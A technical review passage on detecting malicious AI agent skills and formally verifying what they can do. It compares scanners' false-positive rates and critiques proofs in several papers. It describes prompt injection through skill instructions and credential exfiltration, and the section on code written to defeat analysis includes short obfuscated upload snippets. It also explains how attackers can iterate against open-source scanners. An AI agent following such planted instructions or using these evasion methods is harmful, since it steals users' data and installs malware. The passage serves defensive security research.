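Two types of attack account for 12 of the 20 misses. SkillFortify missed all eight cases of dependency confusion, in which a package's name clashes with that of one of the victim's own packages, and four of the eight cases of typosquatting, in which a name imitates a well-known one. To catch either, a scanner needs a list of legitimate names, which a skill's own text does not contain. The other eight misses were three prompt injections (instructions meant to hijack the agent), two uploads over HTTP, and one case each of data theft through DNS, credential theft and an encoded payload. Fourteen of the 20 misses were server configurations, which give a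 scanner little text to examine.

SkillFortify's soundness theorem is about declared capabilities, but the benchmark's labels record only whether the generator put an attack into a skill, so the benchmark doesn't test the theorem. Text patterns also account for all 250 detections on their own. A second method, which looks for encoding combined with an untrusted network address, fired 44 times, always on a skill that a pattern had already flagged.

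The paper is inconsistent about why there were zero false positives. One passage attributes the result to the soundness theorem, claiming that the theorem guarantees every finding is a genuine violation. Soundness guarantees only the converse, that every violation produces a finding. The next section of the paper correctly presents the zero as an observation about these 270 skills.

### How high the true rate could be

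Suppose that the 270 harmless skills are a random sample from a large population, and that SkillFortify flags a share p of that population. A sample without false alarms does not prove that p is zero. Bhardwaj reports a 95% Wilson interval, which contains every p that lies close enough to the observed share p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here n is the sample size, the square root is the standard error of p̂ if the true rate is p, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0, squaring both sides gives p² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p and collecting terms gives

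p ≤ z²/(n + z²).

Since z² is about 3.84, the limit for 270 skills is 3.84/273.84, or 1.40%. The result is therefore compatible with a scanner that wrongly flags about one harmless skill in 71.

The "rule of three" gives a similar limit without a calculator. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance that n harmless skills all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n, or 1.1% for 270 skills. This is lower than the Wilson limit mainly because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while a 95% interval nominally splits it between two.

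Doubling the sample only roughly halves both limits. Lowering the Wilson limit to 0.1% would take 3.84 × 999, or about 3,840, harmless skills with no false alarms.

### Precision when malicious skills are rare

Half the skills in the benchmark are malicious, but the share in a registry is usually far smaller. Bhardwaj cites a scan from February 2026 that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. At that share, 10,000 skills include about 16 malicious ones, and SkillFortify would catch about 15 of them if it kept its benchmark recall. A false positive rate of 1.4% among the other 9,984 would add about 140 false alarms. So about 15 of 155 flagged skills would be malicious, a precision just under 10%.

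The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The 12% is Koi's count for ClawHub in early February, during the ClawHavoc campaign.

| Share malicious | False positive rate | Caught per 10,000 skills | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (benchmark) | 1.4% | 4,630 | 70 | 98.5% |
| 12% (ClawHub) | 1.4% | 1,105 | 124 | 90% |
| 0.16% (registry scan) | 1.4% | 15 | 140 | just under 10% |
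| 0.16% (registry scan) | 0.1% | 15 | 10 | 60% |

Every row is compatible with zero false alarms in 270 skills. A marketplace that planned to delete flagged skills automatically would need to know which row applies to it, and it cannot learn that from the benchmark.

For the same reason, one can't compare a precision from one study with a false positive rate from another. Bhardwaj cites a precision of 86.7% for SkillScan, a tool from a study of 42,447 skills, and says that formal methods can address the remaining 13.3%. If a tool caught every flawed skill, that precision would mean a false positive rate of 15% in a collection where half the skills are flawed, but only 0.15% where 1% are. SkillScan's study also looked for vulnerabilities, which even honest skills can have. The remaining 13.3% of SkillScan's flags are false alarms, which a soundness theorem doesn't reduce.

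### Skills made from templates

The Wilson interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the 270 skills were drawn independently and at random from the skills a user will encounter, but Bhardwaj's generator made them to a specification. Each harmless skill uses only the capabilities it declares, with no extraneous network access, process execution or exposure of environment variables. Many of SkillFortify's patterns match these features. Bhardwaj acknowledges that legitimate skills routinely run interpreters and use the network, and that skills from real installations would be a harder test.

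Generated skills may also be near copies of each other. If, for example, the 270 came from 30 templates and the analyser always gave the same verdict to skills from the same template, the test would amount to 30 observations. The Wilson limit would then be 3.84/33.84, or about 11%.

The malicious half has a similar weakness. Bhardwaj organised SkillFortify's patterns by the same 13 attack types that the generator used, so the 92.6% recall mostly measures whether the scanner finds the attacks it was built to find. In one simplified example from the paper, the malicious skill sends the machine's environment variables to a host whose name begins with "evil".

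### SkillFortify on other people's skills

*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested SkillFortify on 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from three public collections, again counting a skill as flagged if it had any finding of medium severity or above. SkillFortify flagged 272 of the harmless skills (49.9%) and only 212 of the malicious ones (25.3%).

One of the three collections was Bhardwaj's own benchmark, which supplied 90 of the harmless skills. The other 455 came from the ATR Skill Security Benchmark, and all 272 false alarms were on those. SkillFortify's false positive rate was therefore zero on its own benchmark but about 60% on the ATR benchmark, more than forty times the Wilson limit. The published scores also imply that it caught only about 125 of the 749 malicious skills in the other two collections, or 17%, so it was more likely to flag a harmless skill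 there than a malicious one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction file, without the accompanying scripts. Omitting the scripts probably lowered SkillFortify's recall somewhat. It is less likely to explain the false alarms, since more text would normally give a pattern scanner more to match.

Changing the source had much the same effect on a text classifier that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained themselves. The classifier flagged 9.4% of the harmless skills when they drew the test skills at random from the same sources as the training skills, and 62.4% when they tested it on the three collections above, which they had kept out of the training data. Its recall on those collections was still 95.6%, because it tended to treat an unfamiliar style of harmless skill as a sign of malice.

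### Tests on popular skills

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine scanners in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The downloaded skills are much closer to what users install than a set of generated skills. The number of harmless skills flagged ranged from 4 to 2,542.

VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus engines, flagged four of the 4,000 harmless skills (0.1%) but caught only 21.6% of the malicious ones. The choice of skills favoured it, because all 4,000 had passed ClawHub's security screening, which uses VirusTotal according to *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). Skills that VirusTotal flagged were therefore less likely to be in the sample. Sentry's scanner with a language model caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 937 of the harmless ones (23%).

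According to Bhardwaj, the security company Snyk reported no false positives for its own scanner on 100 harmless skills, and a recall of 90–100%. For 0 false positives in 100 skills, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.7%. Guo and colleagues tested the scanner on new skills and measured a false positive rate of 2.1%, which is within that limit, but a recall of only 28.7%. The two tests may have used different versions or settings of the scanner.

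In two smaller tests, developers evaluated their own systems. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines fixed rules, a trial run in an isolated environment and a language model's judgement. The researchers tuned it on 560 skills and tested it on 140 others. It caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 8.3% (Wilson interval 3.6% to 18%). Two thirds of the harmless skills in the full collection came from a public list, and the researchers did not independently check that these were safe. Some of the five flagged skills could therefore be malicious, as could some of the 55 that passed.

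Wang, He and colleagues built MalSkills, which traces how data moves between a skill's files and uses a language model to judge the result. They tested it on 100 malicious skills recovered from ClawHub's archive and 100 popular harmless ones. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless ones. With other language models, it raised between 5 and 24 false alarms.

They also tested MalSkills with parts removed. Without the rules that collect sensitive operations, it flagged none of the 100 harmless skills, but its recall fell to 27%. Its developers could truthfully have advertised this version as having no false positives. Wang, Liu and colleagues found a more extreme case when they ran the scanner SkillSpector without its language model. It flagged only three of their 545 harmless skills, a false positive rate of 0.55%, but none of the 839 malicious ones.

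### Why harmless skills raise alarms

Legitimate skills do many of the things that malicious ones do. Truong-Le and colleagues describe a false alarm on a skill called research-lookup. Its documentation tells the user to download an installation script and run it immediately, which is the vendor's normal setup procedure, though still a risky one. Its code also reads a key from an environment variable and sends it to an outside server, which is how the skill logs in to the service it needs. ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites also involved downloading and running something, so a rule that flags such commands will often flag both legitimate and malicious skills.

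Counting alerts does not help much in telling malicious skills from harmless ones. Truong-Le and colleagues applied public rule collections for YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns, and got an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. The false alarms that Wang, He and colleagues reviewed likewise came from ordinary content such as installation steps, scheduled tasks and web scraping examples.

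Cisco's skill scanner appears in all four of these studies, with very different results:

| Test | Configuration | Harmless skills flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | No language model, high or critical findings only | 6 of 545 (1.1%) | 2.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | No language model | 384 of 4,000 (9.6%) | 35.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No language model, any finding | 33 of 60 (55%) | 91% |
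| Wang, He and colleagues | With GPT-5.3-Codex | 22 of 94 (23%) | 96% |
| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4-mini | 1,465 of 4,000 (37%) | 92.7% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With Qwen3 8B | 40 of 60 (67%) | 85% |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of fifty. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, since counting every finding raises the values in both columns, and part comes from the choice of skills. Neither Cisco's scanner nor SkillFortify has a single false positive rate.

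### A benchmark that overstated the rate

A measured rate can also be higher than the rate in actual use. Wang, He and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. The 5% false positive rate from their test would have meant about 7,500 false alarms, but MalSkills flagged only 620 skills. They reviewed a random 100 of these and confirmed 76 as previously unknown malicious skills. They don't say what the other 24 were, but even if all were false alarms, that would suggest about 150 among the 620, or roughly 0.1% of the skills scanned.

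Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the Wilson interval for 5 of 100 goes no lower than 2.2%. A more likely reason is that popular ClawHub skills do more than the average skill in a registry, and so contain more that looks suspicious. Precision in the sample was at least 76%, against 95% in the test, but it is unclear whether precision fell, because some of the 24 may have been malicious skills that others had already reported. Recall in the registries is unknown, because nobody reviewed the nearly 150,000 skills that MalSkills passed.

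### Recall against authors who can test

People who write harmless skills mostly do so without thinking about scanners, so it at least makes sense to measure what share of their skills a scanner flags. People who write malicious skills have a reason to adapt to the scanner. SkillFortify is open source and takes about half a millisecond per skill, so an attacker can run it on successive drafts and publish the first that gets no medium-severity finding. SkillFortify's recall on that attacker's published skills is then zero, regardless of its recall on the benchmark. Truong-Le and colleagues say they did not test their system against attackers who adapt this way.

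Even when attackers don't adapt to a detector, a few of them can determine its measured recall. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published, 569 of them from just two accounts. VirusTotal caught 88% of the 703, mainly because it caught 99% of those that delivered malware. It caught only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials, so its recall could fall sharply if whoever runs those two accounts switched to stealing credentials.

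## Proofs for skills that are partly written in English

Most of the ClawHavoc skills did their harm through written instructions, and a code analyser has no rules for English. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to prove properties of such skills without analysing the instructions, by restricting what an agent can do after reading them.

A successful proof reduces how often a person must approve a skill's actions. Metere's scheme classes each skill as unverified, declared, tested or formal. The software that runs the agent (the runtime) requires a person to approve every irreversible action of an unverified skill. Once a skill reaches the formal level, the runtime no longer requires approval for irreversible actions within the skill's declared capabilities.

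### Scripts and instructions

A script's possible effects follow from its text and the rules of its programming language. English instructions have effects only through a language model, whose output also depends on its training, the user's messages, earlier tool results and chance. Metere therefore treats the model as an adversary that may request any tool call at any time, and assumes only that the runtime can intercept each call before it reaches the machine.

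Checking only a skill's instructions can miss many malicious skills. In *Structured Security Auditing and Robustness Enhancement for Untrusted Agent Skills* (2026), an automated auditor identified none of the malicious skills in one test set when it read only SKILL.md, and two thirds of them when it read the whole package.

A session's trace lists, in order, every tool call that the model requests and every effect of the scripts that those calls start. Each entry names a capability, such as reading files, and a value, such as a path. Let D be the set of declared capabilities, and let C(τ) be the set of capabilities that appear anywhere in trace τ. The skill has capability containment on that session if

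C(τ) ⊆ D.

A certificate must establish this for every session that the runtime admits. The definition ignores values such as hosts and paths, so a skill that declares network access to one host still satisfies the definition if it contacts another. Metere's analysis of scripts compares these values, although the definition doesn't require it.

### Over-approximating the scripts

The first check resembles the analysis of the notes script, with more detailed summaries. A Python call to `requests.get(u)` counts as network access to any host that `u` might name, and `open(p, "w")` counts as an irreversible write to any path that `p` might name. If a script builds code and runs it, or starts a program that nobody has analysed, the analyser assumes that the script can have any effect. If every rule is correct, the usual soundness theorem applies.

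Metere also claims that a script's exact set of effects is "finite, computable" for mainstream scripting languages, and that existing analysers produce it. In general, the set is neither. A script that opens whatever file the user names has infinitely many possible effects, because each path counts as a separate effect. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can compute the exact set for every script. The soundness proof still holds if the analyser over-approximates the set, because it doesn't need the exact one.

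Metere recommends Semgrep, CodeQL and Pyright for the job. The paper describes abstract interpretation as their "formal core" but cites no soundness theorem for any of them, and none of the tools is designed to report every effect a script can have. Semgrep mainly searches code for patterns. Pyright checks the types of values in Python programs, which doesn't reveal what files a program writes. *Semia* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system that combines CodeQL with a language model and has substantially higher recall than CodeQL alone, so CodeQL alone must miss some vulnerabilities. Someone could build a sound analysis on top of one of these tools, but would have to prove its rules correct.

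### Typing the tool calls

The second check concerns the runtime. Every tool call has to pass through one function, whose input has a refinement type. This is an ordinary type with a condition attached, such as "an integer between 0 and 255". Here the condition is that the call's capability is declared:

{e : tool call | cap(e) ∈ D}.

If the runtime's code passes the type checker and contains no other way to access the machine, the runtime cannot execute an undeclared call, whatever the model outputs.

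A type checker runs before the model has requested any calls, so it cannot inspect them. It can only ensure that the runtime tests each call before carrying it out. Metere advises developers to keep either the type or the run-time test, arguing that having both is redundant. But a developer who kept only the type would have nothing to reject an undeclared call. Metere's own implementation does test calls at run time.

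The paper also derives a limit of log₂(|D| + 1) bits on the information one call can leak, where |D| is the number of declared capabilities. For ten capabilities, this is about 3.5 bits. But the formula counts only which capability the model chose or whether the runtime refused the call. It omits the address and body of a permitted web request, which could contain the agent's whole configuration file.

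### Searching the traces

The third check is whether every change the agent makes to the outside world matches an approved call in the runtime's log, and vice versa. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a session of at most K calls in which the world changed without a matching entry.

With one symbol for each declared capability and one for everything else, there are (|D| + 1)ᴷ traces of length K. For ten capabilities and eight calls, that is 11⁸, or about 210 million, which a computer can check one by one. However, Metere gives a typical bound of about 100 calls, and 11¹⁰⁰ is roughly 10¹⁰⁴, which is too many for any computer to enumerate. A solver may still get an answer, because it can rule out many traces at once.

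In the paper's worked example, a skill fetches a web page from a host under example.com, saves it in a cache folder, reads it back and summarises it. The skill declares network access to those hosts and permission to read the cache. The first check, using Semgrep, finds that the script also writes to the cache. The alarm is correct even though the skill is harmless, and the operator can fix the problem by declaring the write. The calls then pass the second check, and the solver Z3 finds no violation in sessions of up to 100 calls.

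### A theorem that counts refused requests

Metere's composition theorem combines the three checks. If all three succeed and the runtime keeps comparing its log with changes in the world, the skill is supposed to have capability containment on every session the runtime admits.

The theorem is false as stated, because the definition of a trace includes requests that the runtime refused. Suppose a skill declares only file reading, and text in one of the files leads the model to request a payment. The runtime refuses the request and no money moves. But the payment request is in the trace and payment is not in D, so the session violates containment. Since the model may request anything, every skill that leaves some capability undeclared has a possible session that violates containment.

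The proof shows that no undeclared call reaches the machine, but this does not establish its conclusion that no undeclared call appears in the trace. The theorem could still hold if "every session the runtime admits" is read to exclude sessions with refused requests, but it would then not apply to any session in which an attacker got the model to request something forbidden.

A better repair is to count only the effects that happen. Each comes either from a script, which the first check covers, or from a call that the runtime allowed, which the second check covers, so every effect is within the declaration. This argument doesn't use the trace search, which is about the accuracy of the log. It assumes that the agent runs no programs except the analysed scripts. An agent with shell access can write or download a new program that the first check has not examined.

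The abstract admits only one gap in the guarantee, which is that the model may refuse to act. A later section lists three others:

- The model may reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message, which uses no capability and so satisfies containment.
- The world may change between the approval of a call and its execution.
- Someone may trick or force the person who approves calls.

### Proof-carrying skills

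In proof-carrying code, the producer of a program supplies a proof about it, and the user's machine checks the proof without trusting the producer. Metere applies the idea to skills. A proof-carrying skill comes with the results of the three checks and a signed statement that ties them to the skill's list of capabilities. When the runtime starts, it repeats the checks and compares the results. If anything differs, it lowers the skill from "formal" to "declared".

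This procedure detects a skill whose scripts gained an undeclared effect after signing. It protects less against errors in the analyser, because an analyser that missed an effect the first time will miss it again.

The published implementation is simpler than the methods in the paper. It uses regular expressions to look for effects in scripts, and it enumerates traces instead of using a solver. Metere reports that all 53 of its unit tests pass, covering pattern matches, rejected calls, mismatches between the log and what happened, signatures, and tampering.

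The tests are evidence that the code behaves as intended in the cases its developer thought of. The soundness theorem requires the patterns to recognise every way a script can write a file, and the tests don't show that they do. A write that no pattern matches goes unreported, just as the shell commands did when the imagined analyser of the notes script skipped them.

The default implementation also couldn't have completed the worked example by enumeration. After the operator's correction, the skill has three declared capabilities, which gives 4¹⁰⁰ traces of 100 calls, or about 10⁶⁰. The default search appears to depend only on the declared capabilities and the bound, since the implementation identifies it by a hash of the two. Two skills with the same declaration would then get the same result from this check, whatever their scripts and instructions contained.

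### Semia turns instructions into facts

Wen and colleagues try to analyse the instructions themselves. Their tool, Semia, uses a language model to translate a skill into a list of facts, then applies fixed logical rules to those facts.

One example is clawnads, a real skill that gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet. Its instructions require an operator's approval for payments to outside wallets but let transfers between agents go through immediately. An attacker can send the agent a message asking for a transfer of $500 "to my agent account", and the agent may pay without asking anyone, even though no code has malfunctioned. VirusTotal rated the skill harmless. When a language model was asked to judge the skill directly, it flagged the unprotected transfer in one run and dismissed it in the next.

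In simplified form, Semia's facts about this skill include:

```
action(transfer, clawnads)
action_trigger(transfer, external)
call(sign, transfer, crypto_sign)
```

The facts record that the skill has a transfer action, that outside events can start it, and that it signs a cryptocurrency transaction. One of Semia's eleven rules raises an alarm if an action contains a high-privilege call, such as signing a transaction or running a program, and no fact records that a person must approve it. There is no such fact here, so the rule raises an alarm. The rules always give the same answer for the same facts, and each alarm comes with the path that led to it.

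To translate a skill, the model proposes a list of facts, and a program checks the list's structure, for example that every value an action uses has a source. The program then turns the facts back into English and measures what share of the skill's paragraphs, list items and settings they cover. If either check fails, the model tries again, up to five times.

### A guarantee that depends on the translation

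The rules can guarantee at most that the listed facts contain no dangerous path. Extending this guarantee to the skill requires showing that the list includes every dangerous path the skill allows. Wen and colleagues qualify their goal with "given an accepted SDL fact base" (SDL is their language for facts), but neither of the two acceptance checks proves that the facts are true.

Suppose a skill's instructions read "ask the user before large transfers", and the model records that every transfer needs approval. The list is well formed and covers the sentence, so both checks could pass. The rule about missing approval would then not flag small transfers, although the agent may make them without asking. The opposite mistake, leaving out a safeguard the skill has, causes a false alarm.

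A better translator would make fewer such mistakes, but a proof of correctness would need something to compare the translation with. For the notes script, each rule could be checked against the model's formal definition of Python's behaviour. English instructions have no such definition. Their effect on an agent depends on how a particular language model reads them on a particular occasion. Semia also doesn't claim that a safeguard in the instructions will work, since the agent may ignore it.

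A human check can catch some errors. *Skill Coverage* (2026) also uses a language model to extract each skill's requirements, such as using Excel formulas for calculated values. People then check that each requirement comes from the text and concerns something observable. Even so, the paper describes the outcome as "not a claim that skills are complete formal specifications".

The public page for the code, berabuddies' *Semia*, is worded less carefully. It advertises a report of "every capability it may exercise" for each skill, but also explains that a language model does the translation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial wording can make the translator drop facts without the structural check detecting the loss. They assume an attacker who can plant text in emails and web pages but cannot change the skill itself. This excludes a malicious skill author, although four of Semia's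 rules check for signs of one.

### How well Semia performs

Wen and colleagues ran Semia on 13,728 skills from public marketplaces. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 541 without seeing Semia's results and found at least one risk in 301 of them. The 301 include skills written in good faith that an attacker could exploit, so a "positive" here is not necessarily malicious.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
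|---|---|---|
| Semia | 84.5% | 97.7% |
| ClawHub's own scanner | 73.2% | 52.6% |
| VirusTotal | 89.1% | 13.6% |

The figures for ClawHub's scanner come from the 524 skills it had already scanned. Semia missed about seven risky skills and flagged 54 of the 240 clean ones, a false positive rate of 22.5%. In 46 of those 54 cases, the rule about missing approval flagged an action, such as adding a calendar event, that the researchers thought too minor to need approval. Those 46 alarms may well be true under the rule as written.

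The facts and rules seem to help. When the same language model judged skills directly, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 70.7%. The score rose to 86.6% with one attempt at translation followed by the rules, and to 90.6% with repeated attempts. The team also used Semia to find 17 serious vulnerabilities that the registry's maintainers confirmed. One was in a password-management skill that was described as keeping secrets out of the chat but exposed them in three other places an agent could read.

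The labels followed the same eleven categories as Semia's rules, which probably favoured Semia over the other two tools.

### Tracking where text came from

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, track the source of each piece of data, which avoids the need to translate English. Their calculus is a small programming language for agents. Each value has a label that can mark it as untrusted, secret, both or neither, and whatever the program computes from the value inherits the label. If a program sends an untrusted email to the model, the conversation and the model's later replies in it become untrusted. A payment tool can then refuse any recipient or amount labelled untrusted.

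The main result is a noninterference theorem. If the program always finishes and two sets of inputs differ only in untrusted data, the results not labelled untrusted have the same probabilities for both sets, so an attacker who controls the untrusted data cannot affect those results. Likewise, secret inputs cannot affect public results.

A program that may run forever gets a weaker guarantee. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the visible results for the two sets of inputs. Each may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the program never finishes. The theorem states that some ω, with a total of at most 1, satisfies

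μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω

for every result. It follows that the statistical distance between μ and ν is at most the average of the two chances of never finishing.

Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof covers every program in the calculus, including code that the model writes during a run, and it doesn't depend on how the model interprets English. But it doesn't cover ordinary skills with Python scripts, and it assumes that developers label data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools.

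Some tasks, such as paying a bill using details in a file, require the agent to act on untrusted data. The calculus therefore has an `endorse` command that relabels data as trusted. A program that uses it keeps the guarantee for secrets but loses the guarantee that untrusted data can't influence trusted results.

The researchers tested an agent written in the calculus on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in data. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked it to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing `endorse` stops the attack but also makes some legitimate tasks fail. With one model and no attack, the agent completed 36 of 48 tasks with `endorse` and 30 without it.

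### Harm done with ordinary tools

A skill is itself a file of instructions that an agent reads and follows. If the runtime labels those instructions as untrusted, the agent can't use them to decide on a payment or another sensitive action, which makes many skills useless. The runtime can endorse them instead, but then the noninterference theorem no longer protects the user from what a malicious author wrote.

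Metere's checks have a similar limit. Suppose a version of the ClawHavoc attack contained no scripts, declared that it runs programs and uses the network, and instructed the agent to download and run a "required helper". The first check passes because there are no scripts to analyse. The second passes because the agent requests only declared capabilities. The third can pass too, because the log correctly records each request. The skill could then reach the formal level, and the runtime would no longer require a person to approve the call that installs the malware.

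The runtime would have blocked the call if the skill had not declared that it runs programs, so a narrow declaration offers protection. It would not have stopped the original attack on macOS, in which users pasted the command into a terminal themselves. Nor would it stop a weather skill that declares file reading and network access, and whose instructions tell the agent to include its configuration file in each forecast request. Semia has a rule for skills that read credentials and contact an untrusted host, but the rule raises an alarm only if the translator has recorded both steps and marked the file as sensitive.

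## Code written to defeat analysis

The author of a malicious skill can also write its scripts so that their text does not reveal what they do. Suppose someone changes the notes script to this:

```
1  text = read("notes.txt")
2  op = decode(s)
3  call(op, host, text)
4  while n < lines(text): n = n + 1
5  print(n)
```

Here `s` is a fixed string, `decode` turns it into the name of an operation, and `call` runs that operation. Line 3 uploads the notes if the name is "post" and does nothing if it is "skip". The skill still declares only that it reads files.

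An analyser that cannot determine the value of op must assume that line 3 could do anything, so it assigns (WRITE, WRITE) to the line and raises an alarm. The alarm is true if the name is "post" and false if it is "skip". An analyser that has no rule for call and leaves the summary unchanged raises no alarm in either case, so it was never sound for such scripts, like the analyser that skipped shell commands.

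A pattern matcher that searches for `post(` misses an upload if the code conceals that call. SkillFortify has the same weakness wherever its patterns don't cover an operation. Concealment causes a sound analyser to raise false alarms rather than miss operations.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

No improvement in analysers can remove this problem completely. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) proves that no program can detect all viruses without error. It defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose that a detector D is always correct. One can then write a program that runs D on its own text and infects other programs only if D classifies it as not a virus. This program infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus and infects other programs if D doesn't, so D is wrong in both cases.

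The construction that earlier produced a false alarm for every sound analyser also produces a missed virus for any detector that never raises a false alarm.

Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs, whether or not it is malicious. One of his example viruses asks the user's permission, compresses other programs to save space, and attaches itself to them so that it can decompress them later. He also counts a compiler that compiles a new version of itself as a virus. Even a perfect detector of such viruses would therefore flag some useful software.

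A similar argument shows that no program can always decide whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Two versions can be written so that each runs the proposed decision program on the pair. If the answer is "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If the answer is "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically. This is one reason Dalla Preda and colleagues state their guarantees only for a given class of obfuscations.

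Cohen adds that someone can write a detector for any particular virus, and a virus that evades any particular detector. For practical use, he suggests accepting some false positives and false negatives, and reporting events that are rare in normal use. But he warns that an attacker who knows the reporting threshold can keep a virus below it.

### Obfuscation as a loss of completeness

Malware authors can use obfuscation, which is less contrived than Cohen's program. Dalla Preda's thesis, parts of which are joint work with Roberto Giacobazzi, gives a general account of how obfuscation affects an analysis. It describes an obfuscation T by the most detailed property of a program's behaviour that T preserves, and the analyst by an abstraction, because any analysis observes only some properties. If everything the analysis observes follows from what T preserves, T does not defeat it. Otherwise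 T may change the result.

The completeness equation shows where the loss occurs inside an analyser. Take the original notes script without lines 3 and 4, so that it only reads and counts, and let an obfuscator insert these lines after the file is read:

```
k = lines(text)
if k * (k + 1) % 2 == 1:
    post(host, text)
```

One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even, the remainder when divided by 2 is 0, and the upload never runs. Tests like this are called opaque predicates, and one of the disguises described earlier adds them.

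Constant propagation fails here. The file can have any number of lines, so the analyser records "any value" for k and for the product, treats the test as one that can succeed, and raises a false alarm. The equation α∘F = F♯∘α also fails. Let X contain two states at the test, one with k = 1 and one with k = 2. The products are 2 and 6, so neither state goes on to the upload. The analyser's rule works from "any value" and still passes its summary to the upload, so the two sides differ. The script's real accesses and their exact summary are the same as before, but the summary that the analyser computes is now higher.

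A domain that records whether a number is even or odd, and considers the two cases separately, removes the alarm. The product is even if k is even, and also if k is odd, because k + 1 is then even. Part of Dalla Preda's thesis uses abstract interpretation to break such predicates, including tests of whether a fixed number always divides the value of a formula. An obfuscation that defeats one domain can therefore fail against another, but an obfuscator who knows the analyser's domains can pick a test that none of them resolves.

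A sound analyser still misses nothing, so the extra false alarms help an attacker only if people stop reading the alarms, as Meyer warns they do.

### Analysing code built from strings

The line `call(op, host, text)` is a mild case of a wider difficulty. JavaScript, Python and similar languages let a program put together a piece of text while it runs and then execute that text as code, usually with a command called eval. An analyser applies a rule to each line of a program, but it can't do so if the lines don't exist yet. As Arceri and Mastroeni (2020), in *Analyzing Dynamic Code*, explain, the only sound response has been to assume that eval can do anything, which discards all that the analyser knew about the program's variables. They give an example like this one:

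```
x = 1;  a = 1;  y = "a = a + 1;"
while x < 10:
    y = y + y
    eval(y)
    x = x + 1
```

The text in y changes only a, so x always lies between 1 and 9 at the start of a round. An analyser that assumes eval can change any variable cannot establish that range.

Arceri and Mastroeni propose to analyse the generated code too, in four steps:

1. Over-approximate the strings that may reach eval with a finite automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows labelled with characters. It accepts a string if some path from the start to a final state spells it. For y, the automaton accepts "a = a + 1;" repeated any number of times.
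2. Discard strings that cannot be code. The analyser joins the arrows between one punctuation mark and the next into a single arrow that carries a piece of a statement, and drops pieces that no program could contain, such as `hello{`. It keeps `while(x;`, because a finite automaton can't check that brackets match.
3. Turn the remaining automaton into a control-flow graph, a diagram of the order in which statements can run. The graph has to cover every program that eval might execute.
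4. Run the analyser on this graph, and continue after the eval with the result.

In the example, the extracted program repeats a = a + 1 any number of times and never changes x, so the analyser keeps the range of x as 1 to 9. For the disguised notes script, step 1 alone may be enough. If the automaton for op accepts only "skip", the alarm disappears, and if it accepts only "post", the upload is certain whenever line 3 runs.

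Finite automata do not form a Galois connection with sets of strings, because some sets have no most precise automaton. One example is the set ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with equal numbers of each letter. No finite automaton accepts exactly these strings. Any automaton that accepts all of them also accepts at least one other string, and one can always build a more precise automaton that rejects it. The abstraction function α therefore has no most precise automaton to return for this set.

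The soundness proof can do without α. It needs F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)) for every summary a, which means that the rules cover one real step from any state that a covers. Suppose that the analysis has stopped at a table a with F♯(a) ⊑ a. The empty set X₀ lies inside γ(a), and if Xₙ does, then

Xₙ₊₁ = F(Xₙ) ⊆ F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)) ⊆ γ(a).

So every stage lies inside γ(a), and so does every reachable state. Without α, we can't define the best rule, α∘f∘γ, or measure the precision of other rules against it.

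### Where the string analysis loses precision

Because a loop can keep lengthening a string, the automata need a widening. Arceri and Mastroeni use one that merges states from which the automaton can read the same strings, up to a chosen length n. With n = 3, two iterations of a loop that appends "s++;" are enough to create a cycle that accepts any number of repetitions. A smaller n merges more states and loses more information.

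The analysis loses more precision when the cycle falls inside a statement. Suppose a loop appends digits to the string "x=5", so that eval may receive x=5, x=55, x=555 and so on. Each is a different assignment, and no finite control-flow graph of ordinary statements contains them all. The analyser then goes back to assuming that eval can do anything.

In *Improving Dynamic Code Analysis by Code Abstraction*, Mastroeni and Arceri (2021) handle some of these cases by letting one arrow in the graph stand for a whole set of statements. The analyser must be able to describe exactly the values that the set can produce. If the analyser tracks only whether numbers are positive, negative or zero, the set of assignments from x = 1 to x = 5 fails this requirement, because the result, "x is positive", covers many more values than those five. The set of all assignments of a positive number to x meets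 it. Mastroeni and Arceri identify this as a form of completeness, applied to code as well as data, and show how to enlarge any set of statements until it meets the requirement.

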